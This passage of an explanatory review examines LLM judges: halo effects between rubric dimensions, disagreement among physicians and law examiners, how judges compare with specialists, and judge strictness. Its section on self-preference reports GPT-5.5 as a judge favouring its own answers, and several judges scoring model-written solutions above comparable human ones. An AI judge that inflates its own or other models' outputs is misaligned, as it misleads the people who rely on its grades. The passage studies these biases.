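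An answer in the 10th percentile for facts and the 90th for ethics and logic has a difference of 80, so it would probably fall into the first group. If the judge's correlation with people is 0.40 in that group and 0.60 in the other, CorrGap is 0.20, or 20 on Li and Chaturvedi's scale. A judge with no leak should have a CorrGap near zero. Step 3 compares texts with equal marks because a wider spread of marks in one group could by itself raise that group's correlation.

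They tested this on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human marks, using factual consistency with the article as the target. FActScore, a claim-based checker, should have little leak because it checks one small claim at a time. Its CorrGap was 5.0 to 5.9 across three models, and none of the values was statistically significant. An ordinary judge that writes an analysis and then gives a mark had a CorrGap of 12.0 to 22.4, and all of its values were significant.

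Across four tasks and ten models, every judge showed a significant leak on some dimensions, and larger models didn't reliably leak less. The tests used news summaries, review summaries, stories and dialogue, but no ethical cases.

CorrGap treats the human marks as correct, but human raters show halo effects too. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about equally well in both groups, and take this as a sign that the raters were not much affected. But raters who all shared the same halo effect would also agree. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that estimates of the halo effect depend heavily on the method. Estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

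### Removing stray evidence

Li and Chaturvedi also built DimCheck, which edits the judge's written reasoning before the judge settles on a mark. A model takes the other dimensions one at a time and deletes any remark about that dimension rather than the target. The judge then gives a new mark from what is left. In one example, a judge marking a story's relevance to its prompt gave it 2 out of 5, partly because the story lacked a clear structure. After DimCheck deleted that complaint, the judge gave 3, the same as the human mark.

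The improvement was small, with average CorrGap falling from 18.3 to 16.4 with one model, from 16.1 to 14.2 with another and from 16.4 to 13.9 with a third. The correlation with human marks barely changed. DimCheck edited more than half of the judges' reasoning but changed only 8–10% of the marks. Editing the reasoning for SummEval took about 120 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the original grading. A smaller model trained for the job cut this to about 20 minutes. Simply telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions didn't reliably help.

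Deciding what to delete would be harder in an ethical case. A judge marking the ethics of the BRCA1 answer might write that the answer underestimates the harm to the sister because its risk figure is wrong. That remark is about a fact, but it is also a good reason to lower the mark for weighing harms. Deleting it would make the factual and ethical marks more independent, but it would also make the ethical mark less accurate.

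### One call or several

An LLM judge can mark all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls are a common precaution against halo effects. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges both ways on nine sets of human-graded texts. Separate calls required one request per criterion, but the cost rose by a much smaller factor than the number of requests. The choice didn't change the study's main conclusions about how LLM judges compare with cheaper models that only pick from a fixed set of verdicts.

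Marking each dimension in a separate call doesn't remove the leak, because the judge still reads the whole text each time. In Li and Chaturvedi's tests, marking all dimensions together instead of separately raised average CorrGap from 16.4 to 20.5 with one model and from 18.3 to 18.9 with another, but lowered it from 16.1 to 15.2 with the third.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) puts all of a task's criteria, up to 77, into one request so that the judge has the complete context for each mark. A separate call for each criterion can include the whole answer, but it leaves out what the judge found on the other criteria. A judge marking only the ethics of the BRCA1 answer might then assume the 5% figure is correct.

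As a compromise, JADE checks the facts first and passes the results to the judge for the reasoning items that depend on them. For the BRCA1 answer, the ethics judge would receive the fact that the sister's risk is about 50%, but not the mark for logic. The ethics mark could then reflect the factual error, which is the only dependence that matters here, although information about the error could still make the judge harsher on criteria the error doesn't affect.

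## How far do specialists agree with one another?

If one physician says an answer meets a criterion and another says it doesn't, an LLM judge will agree with exactly one of them whatever verdict it gives, so the comparison can't show whether the judge is right. The more often specialists disagree, the less we can learn about a judge's accuracy from its agreement with one of them.

Disagreement between specialists also limits how often a judge can agree with them. If two physicians grade every answer and disagree on 22.5% of them, the best possible judge would match both physicians on the other 77.5% and one of them on the rest. It would match about 89% of all their verdicts (77.5 + 22.5/2).

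### How often physicians split

That 22.5% is the real rate in HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's medical benchmark. To test LLM judges, OpenAI had each physician read a health conversation, an AI answer and a criterion, then mark the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders.

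The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77% of their verdicts were passes, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, below the usual threshold for moderate agreement. Specialists grading reports for ProfBench had a far higher kappa on much narrower criteria, and so did MoReBench's philosophers, if the reported figure is right.

Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated where the variation in the verdicts comes from, counting each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0.

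| Source | Share of variation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including the answer itself |

The small physician share means a few harsh or generous graders don't explain the disagreement. Leaving out the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

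Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole remainder as noise, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases or judge differently from one day to the next. This overstates the noise, because their calculation doesn't separate out differences between answers. Some answers clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't, and these differences add to the remainder even when the physicians agree.

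The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two matching verdicts have a variance of 0 and two opposite ones 0.5, so a split rate of 22.5% gives an average variance of about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians accounts for roughly 60% of the variation. About 20 percentage points of the remainder come from real differences between answers.

It was hard to predict which cases the physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer, ranked a disputed case above an agreed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark designers therefore can't easily identify the disputed cases in advance and send only those to a third physician.

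### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern involved missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

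Specialists disagreed in 28% of cases when information was missing (odds of 0.39) and in 13.2% when nothing was uncertain (odds of 0.15), so missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer, made no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.01).

One likely reason is that the physicians were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two physicians can prefer different treatments and still agree that an answer explains the uncertainty fairly. But if a question leaves out the patient's age, each physician has to assume one, and their assumptions may differ.

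Adding the missing context might help less than these odds suggest. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between criteria. When a question is vague, graders may have to decide whether the answer asks for the right details, which could itself be a harder judgement. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of HealthBench cases about seeking context, the highest rate among its seven topics.

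Specialists disagreed slightly more often about value-laden criteria, which call for a judgement about what is good or appropriate. When a criterion was one standard deviation more value-laden than average, the odds of disagreement were about 22% higher, which would raise a disagreement rate of 22.5% to about 26%. How value-laden the criterion was, its length and the length of the answer together explained 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

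That is weak evidence about ethics. Three LLMs decided which criteria were value-laden, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They labeled 70% of the criteria value-laden, which left few others for comparison. Judging whether medical advice is appropriate is also different from judging a moral argument about a patient and her sister.

### A missing section number in the Thai bar exam

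HealthBench's yes-or-no verdicts don't show why two physicians disagree. A study of the Thai bar exam offers more explanation, because it includes some of the examiners' comments. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners score the same 15 essay answers, each out of 10. All three had the question, a reference answer and the official grading regulation. The researchers deliberately didn't have them discuss their standards first.

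On 12 of the answers, the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 1.6 points, although one answer got 0, 4 and 3. On the other three answers, the examiners split into two groups.

| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

The study's abstract reports five contested answers, but the marks show this split on only three. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 for all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three.

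All three candidates answered the same question, which was whether a seller could demand payment from a company. The company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the reference answer, the seller can demand payment because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who act in good faith. The three candidates reached the same conclusion, but according to the study they didn't name that section.

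Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 points if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7–8 if it is "good". The regulation has no rule for a correct answer that leaves out the decisive section. Examiner A gave the first answer "minimal credit" because of the omission, while Examiner B considered the section "implicit but not named" and gave the answer 7 points.

On the first answer, which the study prints in translation, the examiners disagreed about how much credit a candidate deserves for having roughly the right idea but citing the wrong rule. The candidate argued that outsiders could not be expected to know about the new directors, which is close to the good-faith rule, but cited only Section 66, on acting within a company's purposes. Examiner A objected that the answer left out the relevant section and did not spell out the good-faith exception.

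On the second answer, A complained that the candidate had reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route". Two LLM judges also described this answer differently. Claude 4.6 Opus gave it credit for relying on good faith under Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that it didn't name the section. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the split to two legitimate readings of the same regulation. That fits the first answer well, but some of the disagreement over the second may be about what the candidate wrote.

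Twenty-six LLM judges marked the 15 answers using the same materials as the examiners. On the three contested answers, 22 judges gave an average of 5 or more, at or near the level of B and C's marks. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, gave marks close to A's, averaging 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5.

If the judges had split like the examiners, eight or nine of them would have agreed with A. But three examiners are too few to show how common A's view is among Thai examiners, so the judges may or may not be representative of the profession. Many judges also took a middle position, and only 16 of the 26 had averages between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's marks. Three leading models gave the first answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5 and rated its reasoning "acceptable", which is between A's view and that of B and C.

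Those three models reached an alpha of 0.77 with one another on the 15 answers, more than twice the examiners' 0.36. None of them ever marked a contested answer as A did, but a developer who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the models were better graders. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average would also favour the majority's reading.

### What examiners learned before LLMs

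In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), professors from 16 US law schools marked the same 80 answers to a question on contract law. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all the professors' grades. The formula that relates these two figures gives 0.73 for two professors and 0.81 for three, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra graders.

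Klein and Hart considered this high agreement. But longer answers got higher marks (a correlation of 0.56), and the average marks of two people without legal training correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. Length may partly reflect how much law an answer covers. Even so, laypeople could see some of what the professors rewarded, so a reliability of 0.96 doesn't prove that the marks measured only legal skill.

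In Germany, Hufeld had 23 people mark 15 beginners' law exams, with 15 or 16 people marking each exam (*Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, "Every marking a different grade", 2024). The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Two graders would usually differ by less, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of graders. But Hufeld estimates that only 42% of marks fall within one point of an exam's average.

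In *SoK*, a survey of research on grading open-text legal answers, Nagl (2026) notes that the graders in this experiment had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. Written criteria help, but they aren't enough. Nagl cites a British project in which shared criteria didn't make law marking consistent unless the markers also compared and discussed their marks. Other studies in the survey found that graders tend to give marks closer to one they have already seen, so a second grader shouldn't see the first one's mark.

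US bar examiners have built several of these lessons into the new NextGen bar exam. According to Light and Shoemaker (2025), who work on its grading, two people independently mark every written answer. The organisers also hide answers with known marks among the real ones, which alerts graders when their standards start to drift. If two marks differ by more than a set amount, a team leader reviews the answer or a group of graders discusses it. Every candidate gets a single result, as a licensing exam requires, but the final mark doesn't show whether the graders disagreed over a slip or over what good legal reasoning is.

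### What to do about a disagreement

How to handle a disagreement between graders depends on its cause. A simple way to find the cause is to show them the disputed passage and ask each to explain their judgment.

A grader who misread "5%" as "50%" in the flawed BRCA1 answer will change the verdict once someone points to the number, so re-marking is enough to fix a careless error like this. Nobody knows how many of the disagreements between physicians in HealthBench come from such errors, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

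Re-marking can introduce bias. An article in The Bar Examiner advises that anyone who re-marks papers just below the pass mark should consider re-marking those just above it too. Otherwise, correcting errors can only help candidates. The same problem arises when testing an LLM judge. If physicians look again only at cases where they disagreed with the judge, every change they make will raise the judge's score, and the errors they share with it will remain.

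Re-marking doesn't help if the graders lack information, such as which country's law applies in the BRCA1 case. This can be fixed by adding the country to the question and collecting new answers, since the old ones responded to a different question. But real users often leave such details out, and if a test needs to measure how a model copes with that, it is better to keep the question and change the criterion, for example by requiring the answer to state which country's law it assumes.

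Some disagreements remain even when the graders have read the answer carefully and have all the facts. Two ethicists might disagree about whether the BRCA1 answer weighs confidentiality against harm properly, because it leaves out the possibility that the sister may not want to know. One would pass that 3-point criterion and the other would fail it, so the answer would get 9 or 6 points out of 13. Reporting both grades with the reasons for them is best for a principled difference like this, because the average, 7.5, is a grade that neither ethicist gave. In the Thai exam, the first contested answer would average 5.3, which counts as "acceptable" under the regulation, although one examiner considered its reasoning unusable and the other two considered it good.

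An institution can settle some principled differences by making a rule. The Thai Bar Council could decide how many points to deduct for a missing section, and its examiners would have to follow that rule. Nobody has similar authority to decide how much the sister's possible wish not to know should count. German law allows for such differences between candidates and examiners. According to Nagl, an examiner there is not allowed to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, but may give it fewer points if the argument is weak.

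Nagl recommends that tests of LLM judges accept a set of grades wherever several are defensible. The survey cites an experiment in which judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. For the first contested Thai answer, the set would include marks of 0–1 and 7–8. A mark of 5.5 would fall outside both ranges, although it would be very close to the examiners' average. Each grade in the set needs a stated reason, since a careless mark would otherwise count as defensible.

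## How do general-purpose LLM judges compare with specialist graders?

Because specialists disagree so often, a fair comparison measures a judge's agreement with a specialist against the agreement between two specialists. The two are about equal in some studies, but in others the judge falls well short, and the reasons for the gap help show when a judge can do a specialist's work.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

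*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, found a clear gap between an LLM judge and specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. GPT-4 and members of the public also judged the same pairs.

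| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with the experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The study's abstract includes only the higher figures, 68% and 64%, from when GPT-4 was told to act as an expert. But that instruction may have made very little difference. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each were based on 25 questions. If so, the instruction changed the result on one question in each field.

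In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a patient. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 generally didn't flag such dangers, and its explanations often just repeated details from the answers.

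Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agreed with the public because its developers had trained it largely on the preferences of non-experts. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so these percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

### Judges with an expert's criteria

LLM judges do much better when specialists have written down what to look for. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information a grader would need. With criteria like these, the specialist does much of the difficult work in advance, so a judge given "Gives the sister's chance of carrying the variant as about 50%" doesn't have to know any genetics.

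To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the tasks. Tasks had 17 or 18 criteria on average, so each grader would have given roughly 3,500 verdicts.

| Grader | Kappa with the experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

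The two best judges scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so they did about as well as the expert overall. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did somewhat worse. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

A judge can match a second expert without being accurate, though. In three studies with expert-written criteria, the best judges had similar macro F1 scores of about 80 on PRBench, 79 on ProfBench and 78 on MoReBench. The specialists scored about 81, 96 and 75 respectively. Judges with similar scores therefore looked as good as specialists on PRBench, better on MoReBench and far worse on ProfBench. The comparison is rough, since macro F1 depends partly on how many criteria the answers meet, but it suggests that a rating of "as good as an expert" often reflects how much the experts disagree more than how well the judge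 performs.

### Judges relying on their own expertise

In a large medical study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) let the judges decide for themselves what makes an answer good. The researchers collected questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. Examples include whether fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is safe in pregnancy and how large a spot on the lung must be to count as a mass. The resulting benchmark, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions from 30 specialties.

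Four systems answered the questions: OpenEvidence itself and three leading general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Without knowing which system had written which answer, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. For each pair, they chose the better answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

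The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria. On accuracy, when they saw the answers without citations, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini were close to even, at −1.5 and −2.1 points, and GPT-5.5 was last at −21.

OpenEvidence, which had a commercial interest in this result, helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, none of the study's authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Just over half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller but still clear among those who didn't, at 23 points instead of 34. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which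 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose tools above specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several measures.

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. Their prompt contained an instruction to act as an expert US physician and a one-line question for each dimension, such as "Which response is more factually accurate?", but no list of what a good answer should contain. According to the study, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the others.

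The study measures this with Kendall's tau, averaged over the five dimensions. Four systems form six pairs per dimension, or 30 pairs across all five. If there were no ties, the averages can be converted back into counts of pairs. The last row of the table compares physicians who had OpenEvidence accounts with those who didn't, and was calculated from the study's published scores.

| Comparison | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
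|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with physicians | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with physicians | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| Three judges pooled, with physicians | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 with physicians | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |
| Physicians with accounts and those without | 0.67 | 25 of 30 |

Random rankings would match on about 15 pairs, so GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than chance. Gemini came fairly close to the level of agreement between the two groups of physicians, who also disagreed on some pairs, partly because some systems were nearly tied. On accuracy, for example, a judge that ranked Gemini just ahead of Claude would fail to match on that pair, though the two were only 0.6 points apart.

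The negative values also show that the agreement about the best system had exceptions. Three of the six pairs on each dimension include OpenEvidence, so a judge that ranked it first would order at least those three correctly, and its tau would be zero or higher. GPT-5.5 and the pooled judges must therefore each have ranked another system first on at least one dimension.

These figures compare rankings built from hundreds of comparisons, so they don't show how often a judge would agree with a single physician. That might not be a demanding standard, because when two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 on ease of verification. The researchers also set the judges' thinking to "minimal", so the judges may be capable of better results.

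### Does the rubric supply the expertise?

PRBench and Real-POCQi together suggest that LLM judges match specialists only when the rubric supplies the expertise, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. PRBench covers law and finance and counts yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, while Real-POCQi covers medicine and compares rankings of just four systems. The studies also used different models as judges.

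A proper test would have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the specialists' criteria, then compare both sets of grades with the specialists' own. The closest evidence is the study of dangerous omissions by DeLucia and colleagues. Judges did far better with clinicians' criteria, but those results came from different questions and were measured against another model's verdicts.

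Other results only partly fit the explanation. In the Polish exam for procurement judges, the criteria were broad and GPT-4o overlooked arguments that the examiners considered badly flawed, as the explanation predicts. On ProfBench, however, the criteria were narrow and the LLM judges still did much worse than specialists. Even when a criterion specifies what to look for, the judge still has to recognise whether a long report contains it.

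The strongest challenge comes from a study in which a judge did well without such a list. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes AI research ideas and used LLM judges to grade them. To check the judges, they had three human experts score 72 of the ideas on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, while those of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, correlated with the experts' at 0.59.

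The judge had a written definition of each dimension but no description of what a good idea on each topic should contain. For several dimensions, the researchers also gave it related papers, which may have supplied some of the knowledge that a rubric supplies elsewhere. The experts saw only the topic and the idea.

The match is also less certain than it looks. With 72 ideas, a single correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The judge's scores may have been compared with each expert's or with the average of all three, which is less noisy and so tends to give a higher correlation. If single experts correlate with each other at 0.57, a fourth expert should correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.67, so 0.59 would be a little low if the judge was compared with the average.

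Even with these doubts, GPT-6 Astra was clearly using knowledge of its own. Weaker judges with the same material did worse, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. This suggests a broader explanation, that judges need expertise but can get it from the rubric, reference material or their training, and that stronger models need less of it written down. AI research may suit stronger models especially well because their training data includes so much about it.

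Soundness was the only dimension on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less closely than they agreed with one another. It is also the closest to a check of logic, since it covers whether the assumptions are clear and whether the expected results follow from the proposed method. Liu and colleagues found that soundness scores rose when the system described the same idea in more detail, from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 in one version of the system. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a fuller account can close real gaps in an argument, but it also means that a judge's soundness score depends on how much of the reasoning is written out.

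### Can a judge replace a human grader?

Kappas and correlations show how closely a judge agrees with people, but they don't say when the agreement is good enough to do without one of them. Calderon and colleagues proposed a way of deciding this in 2025, the alternative annotator test. It asks whether the judge agrees with a group of graders about as well as a member of the group does:

1. Leave out one human grader and use the remaining graders' marks as the standard.
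2. For each answer that the left-out grader marked, see whether that grader or the judge came closer to the standard. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well, and the same share for the grader.
4. Test whether the data rule out that the judge's share is lower than the grader's by a set margin, ε, or more. If they do, the judge wins against that grader.
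5. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three lawyers score an answer 60, 50 and 54 out of 100, and the LLM judge scores it 55. To compare the judge with the first lawyer, we average the other two lawyers' scores, which gives 52. The judge is 3 points from that average and the first lawyer is 8 points from it, so this answer counts in the judge's favor.

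The margin allows the judge to do slightly worse than the person it would replace, because the judge is much cheaper. The margin is 0.15 when the human graders are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs more.

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to German law exams. They chose three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a group of five marked each solution without knowing who had written it. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a ten-part rubric and a reference solution.

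| | Human-written solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 30 | 15 |
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers the judge won against | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

The human-written column includes the solutions written with AI help. The researchers then repeated the test using only the mark of the expert who had written the case as the standard. The judge again won against three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions and none on the model-written ones.

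The small sample explains part of the failure. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, so a judge had to do better on almost all of them to win. Claude Opus 4.7, one of five other judges in the study, was at least as close to the standard as one reviewer on seven of nine solutions, which was not enough to win.

But the sample doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as one reviewer on only one of 11 model-written solutions. Averaged across the reviewers, the share of solutions on which it was at least as close fell from 62% for human-written solutions to 41% for model-written ones. The model-written solutions weren't unusually hard for people to agree on, either. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.69 on these, 0.71 on the solutions people wrote alone and 0.46 on those they wrote with AI.

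The pass is uncertain too, because with only five reviewers the 95% confidence interval for the judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction rather than an established finding. The reviewers were also roughly at the level of law students around their first state exam, so a pass means the judge could stand in for an advanced student rather than a professor.

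The difference between the two columns matters because most LLM judges are used to grade other models. A judge that agrees well with examiners on students' essays could still be unreliable on answers like the flawed one in the BRCA1 case. Nobody knows exactly why the judge did worse on model-written solutions, but it may be because models write in good legal form even when the substance is wrong. In the wider benchmark, Nagl and colleagues found many model-written solutions that were well structured but argued from the wrong legal rules.

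### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can rank answers in the same order and still give very different marks, because one is stricter. In BenGER, six models judged the 45 solutions that human reviewers had also marked. The table shows how far each judge's marks were above or below the reviewers' average, in points out of 100.

| Judge | Human-written solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
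| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Five of the six judges favoured model-written solutions over human-written ones more than people did when marking the same texts, though only the figures for Gemini and Qwen differ significantly from zero. This bias would distort any contest between people and models. If Gemini were the judge, a model's solution would start about 11 points ahead of an equally good human one.

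Severity matters less when the aim is only to rank models. When the judges graded solutions by 12 AI systems, the other five judges' rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions that reached the pass mark of 50 ranged from 58% with Opus to 88% with Qwen. Subtracting each judge's average excess from its marks lowered Qwen's pass rate to 58%, close to GPT-5.4-mini's 62%, but lowered Gemini's too far, from 74% to 46%.

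A correction like this works only if the judge is too strict or too lenient by about the same amount each time. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, describe a case where the amount varied. Four models recommended treatments for 40 fictional patients with blood vessel disease, and two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, then graded all the answers with the same six criteria.

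| Answers by | Marks from Claude (out of 480) | Marks from GPT-4o (out of 480) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

Claude gave Gemini 158 more points than GPT-4o did, but gave Llama 31 fewer. The paper's text is wrong that both judges scored Gemini at 63% or below, since Claude's 431 points come to 90%.

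The large gap comes from 15 answers in which Gemini mixed up the patients and recommended treatment for the wrong case. Claude still gave these answers partial credit for good medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost nothing. The criteria covered things like agreement with guidelines and quality of reasoning, and apparently left each judge to decide how to score sound advice about the wrong patient. The Thai bar examiners split similarly over a point their regulation didn't cover. GPT-4o's scoring seems more sensible here, because advice about another patient could be dangerous, but the study included no human graders to settle the matter.

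The intraclass correlation between the two judges was only 0.15, partly because they interpreted the rubric differently. Both also gave high marks to nearly all of GPT-4o's and Claude's answers, which left little variation in the scores and so lowered the correlation.

### Favouring their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Testing for it requires an independent standard, usually the marks of human specialists, because the judge's own answers may deserve the high marks it gives them.

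In Real-POCQi, physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on all five dimensions when they saw them without citations. As a judge, GPT-5.5 correlated negatively with the physicians. What Feng and colleagues call its notably high self-preference, which was strongest on accuracy and clinical usefulness, helps to explain this.

GPT-5.5 may have favoured its own answers because they were short, rather than because it recognised them as its own. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, while physicians tended to prefer longer answers, even on accuracy. A judge that favoured shorter answers would therefore have ranked GPT-5.5's too high, whoever had written them. Under either explanation, GPT-5.5's scores would be inflated.

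Other judges show little sign of the problem. In the endovascular study, Claude and GPT-4o each gave the other more points than itself (see the table above). Without human marks, we can't rule out that each still scored its own answers too high.

In BenGER, GPT-5.4-mini ranked its own solutions sixth among the 12 systems, while the other five judges ranked them seventh or eighth. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself fourth, although GPT-5.4-mini ranked it second. Self-preference therefore seems to have had little effect on these rankings. The detailed rubric and reference solution may have limited the effect of the judges' own preferences, which would be another benefit of having specialists write the criteria. The judges and the subject also differed from those in Real-POCQi, so this explanation is a guess.

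The InsightPro check couldn't have detected most self-preference, because GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas that it judged, and adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change a correlation. Its correlation of 0.59 shows that it could tell its better ideas from its worse ones, but not whether it would have graded another model's or a person's ideas fairly.

The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different developer, which should help when comparing models with each other. It helps less when comparing a person's answer with a model's, because most of the judges in BenGER were also too generous to solutions from other companies' models.

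## Do specialised judge models or panels of judges do better?

On long answers in medicine and law, neither specialised judges nor panels have clearly beaten a single leading general-purpose model with a good rubric. Further training might supply expertise that a general-purpose judge may lack, and pooling several judges might even out their individual biases, such as being too generous to answers written by models.

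### How developers train a judge

The simplest way to train a specialised judge is to fine-tune a model on graded answers. The model is given an answer and the rubric, and training makes it more likely to write the grade that a person gave. Preference training uses two gradings of the same answer and makes the model more likely to write the better one relative to the worse one. Many researchers skip training and write a field-specific prompt for a general-purpose model instead, for example by telling it to act as a radiologist or showing it a few graded reports.

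Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, combined several kinds of training. They taught Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to compare two answers by writing out a discussion between several imaginary judges:

1. They took 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one.
2. Several strong models judged each pair separately, then discussed it if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, a final judge decided.
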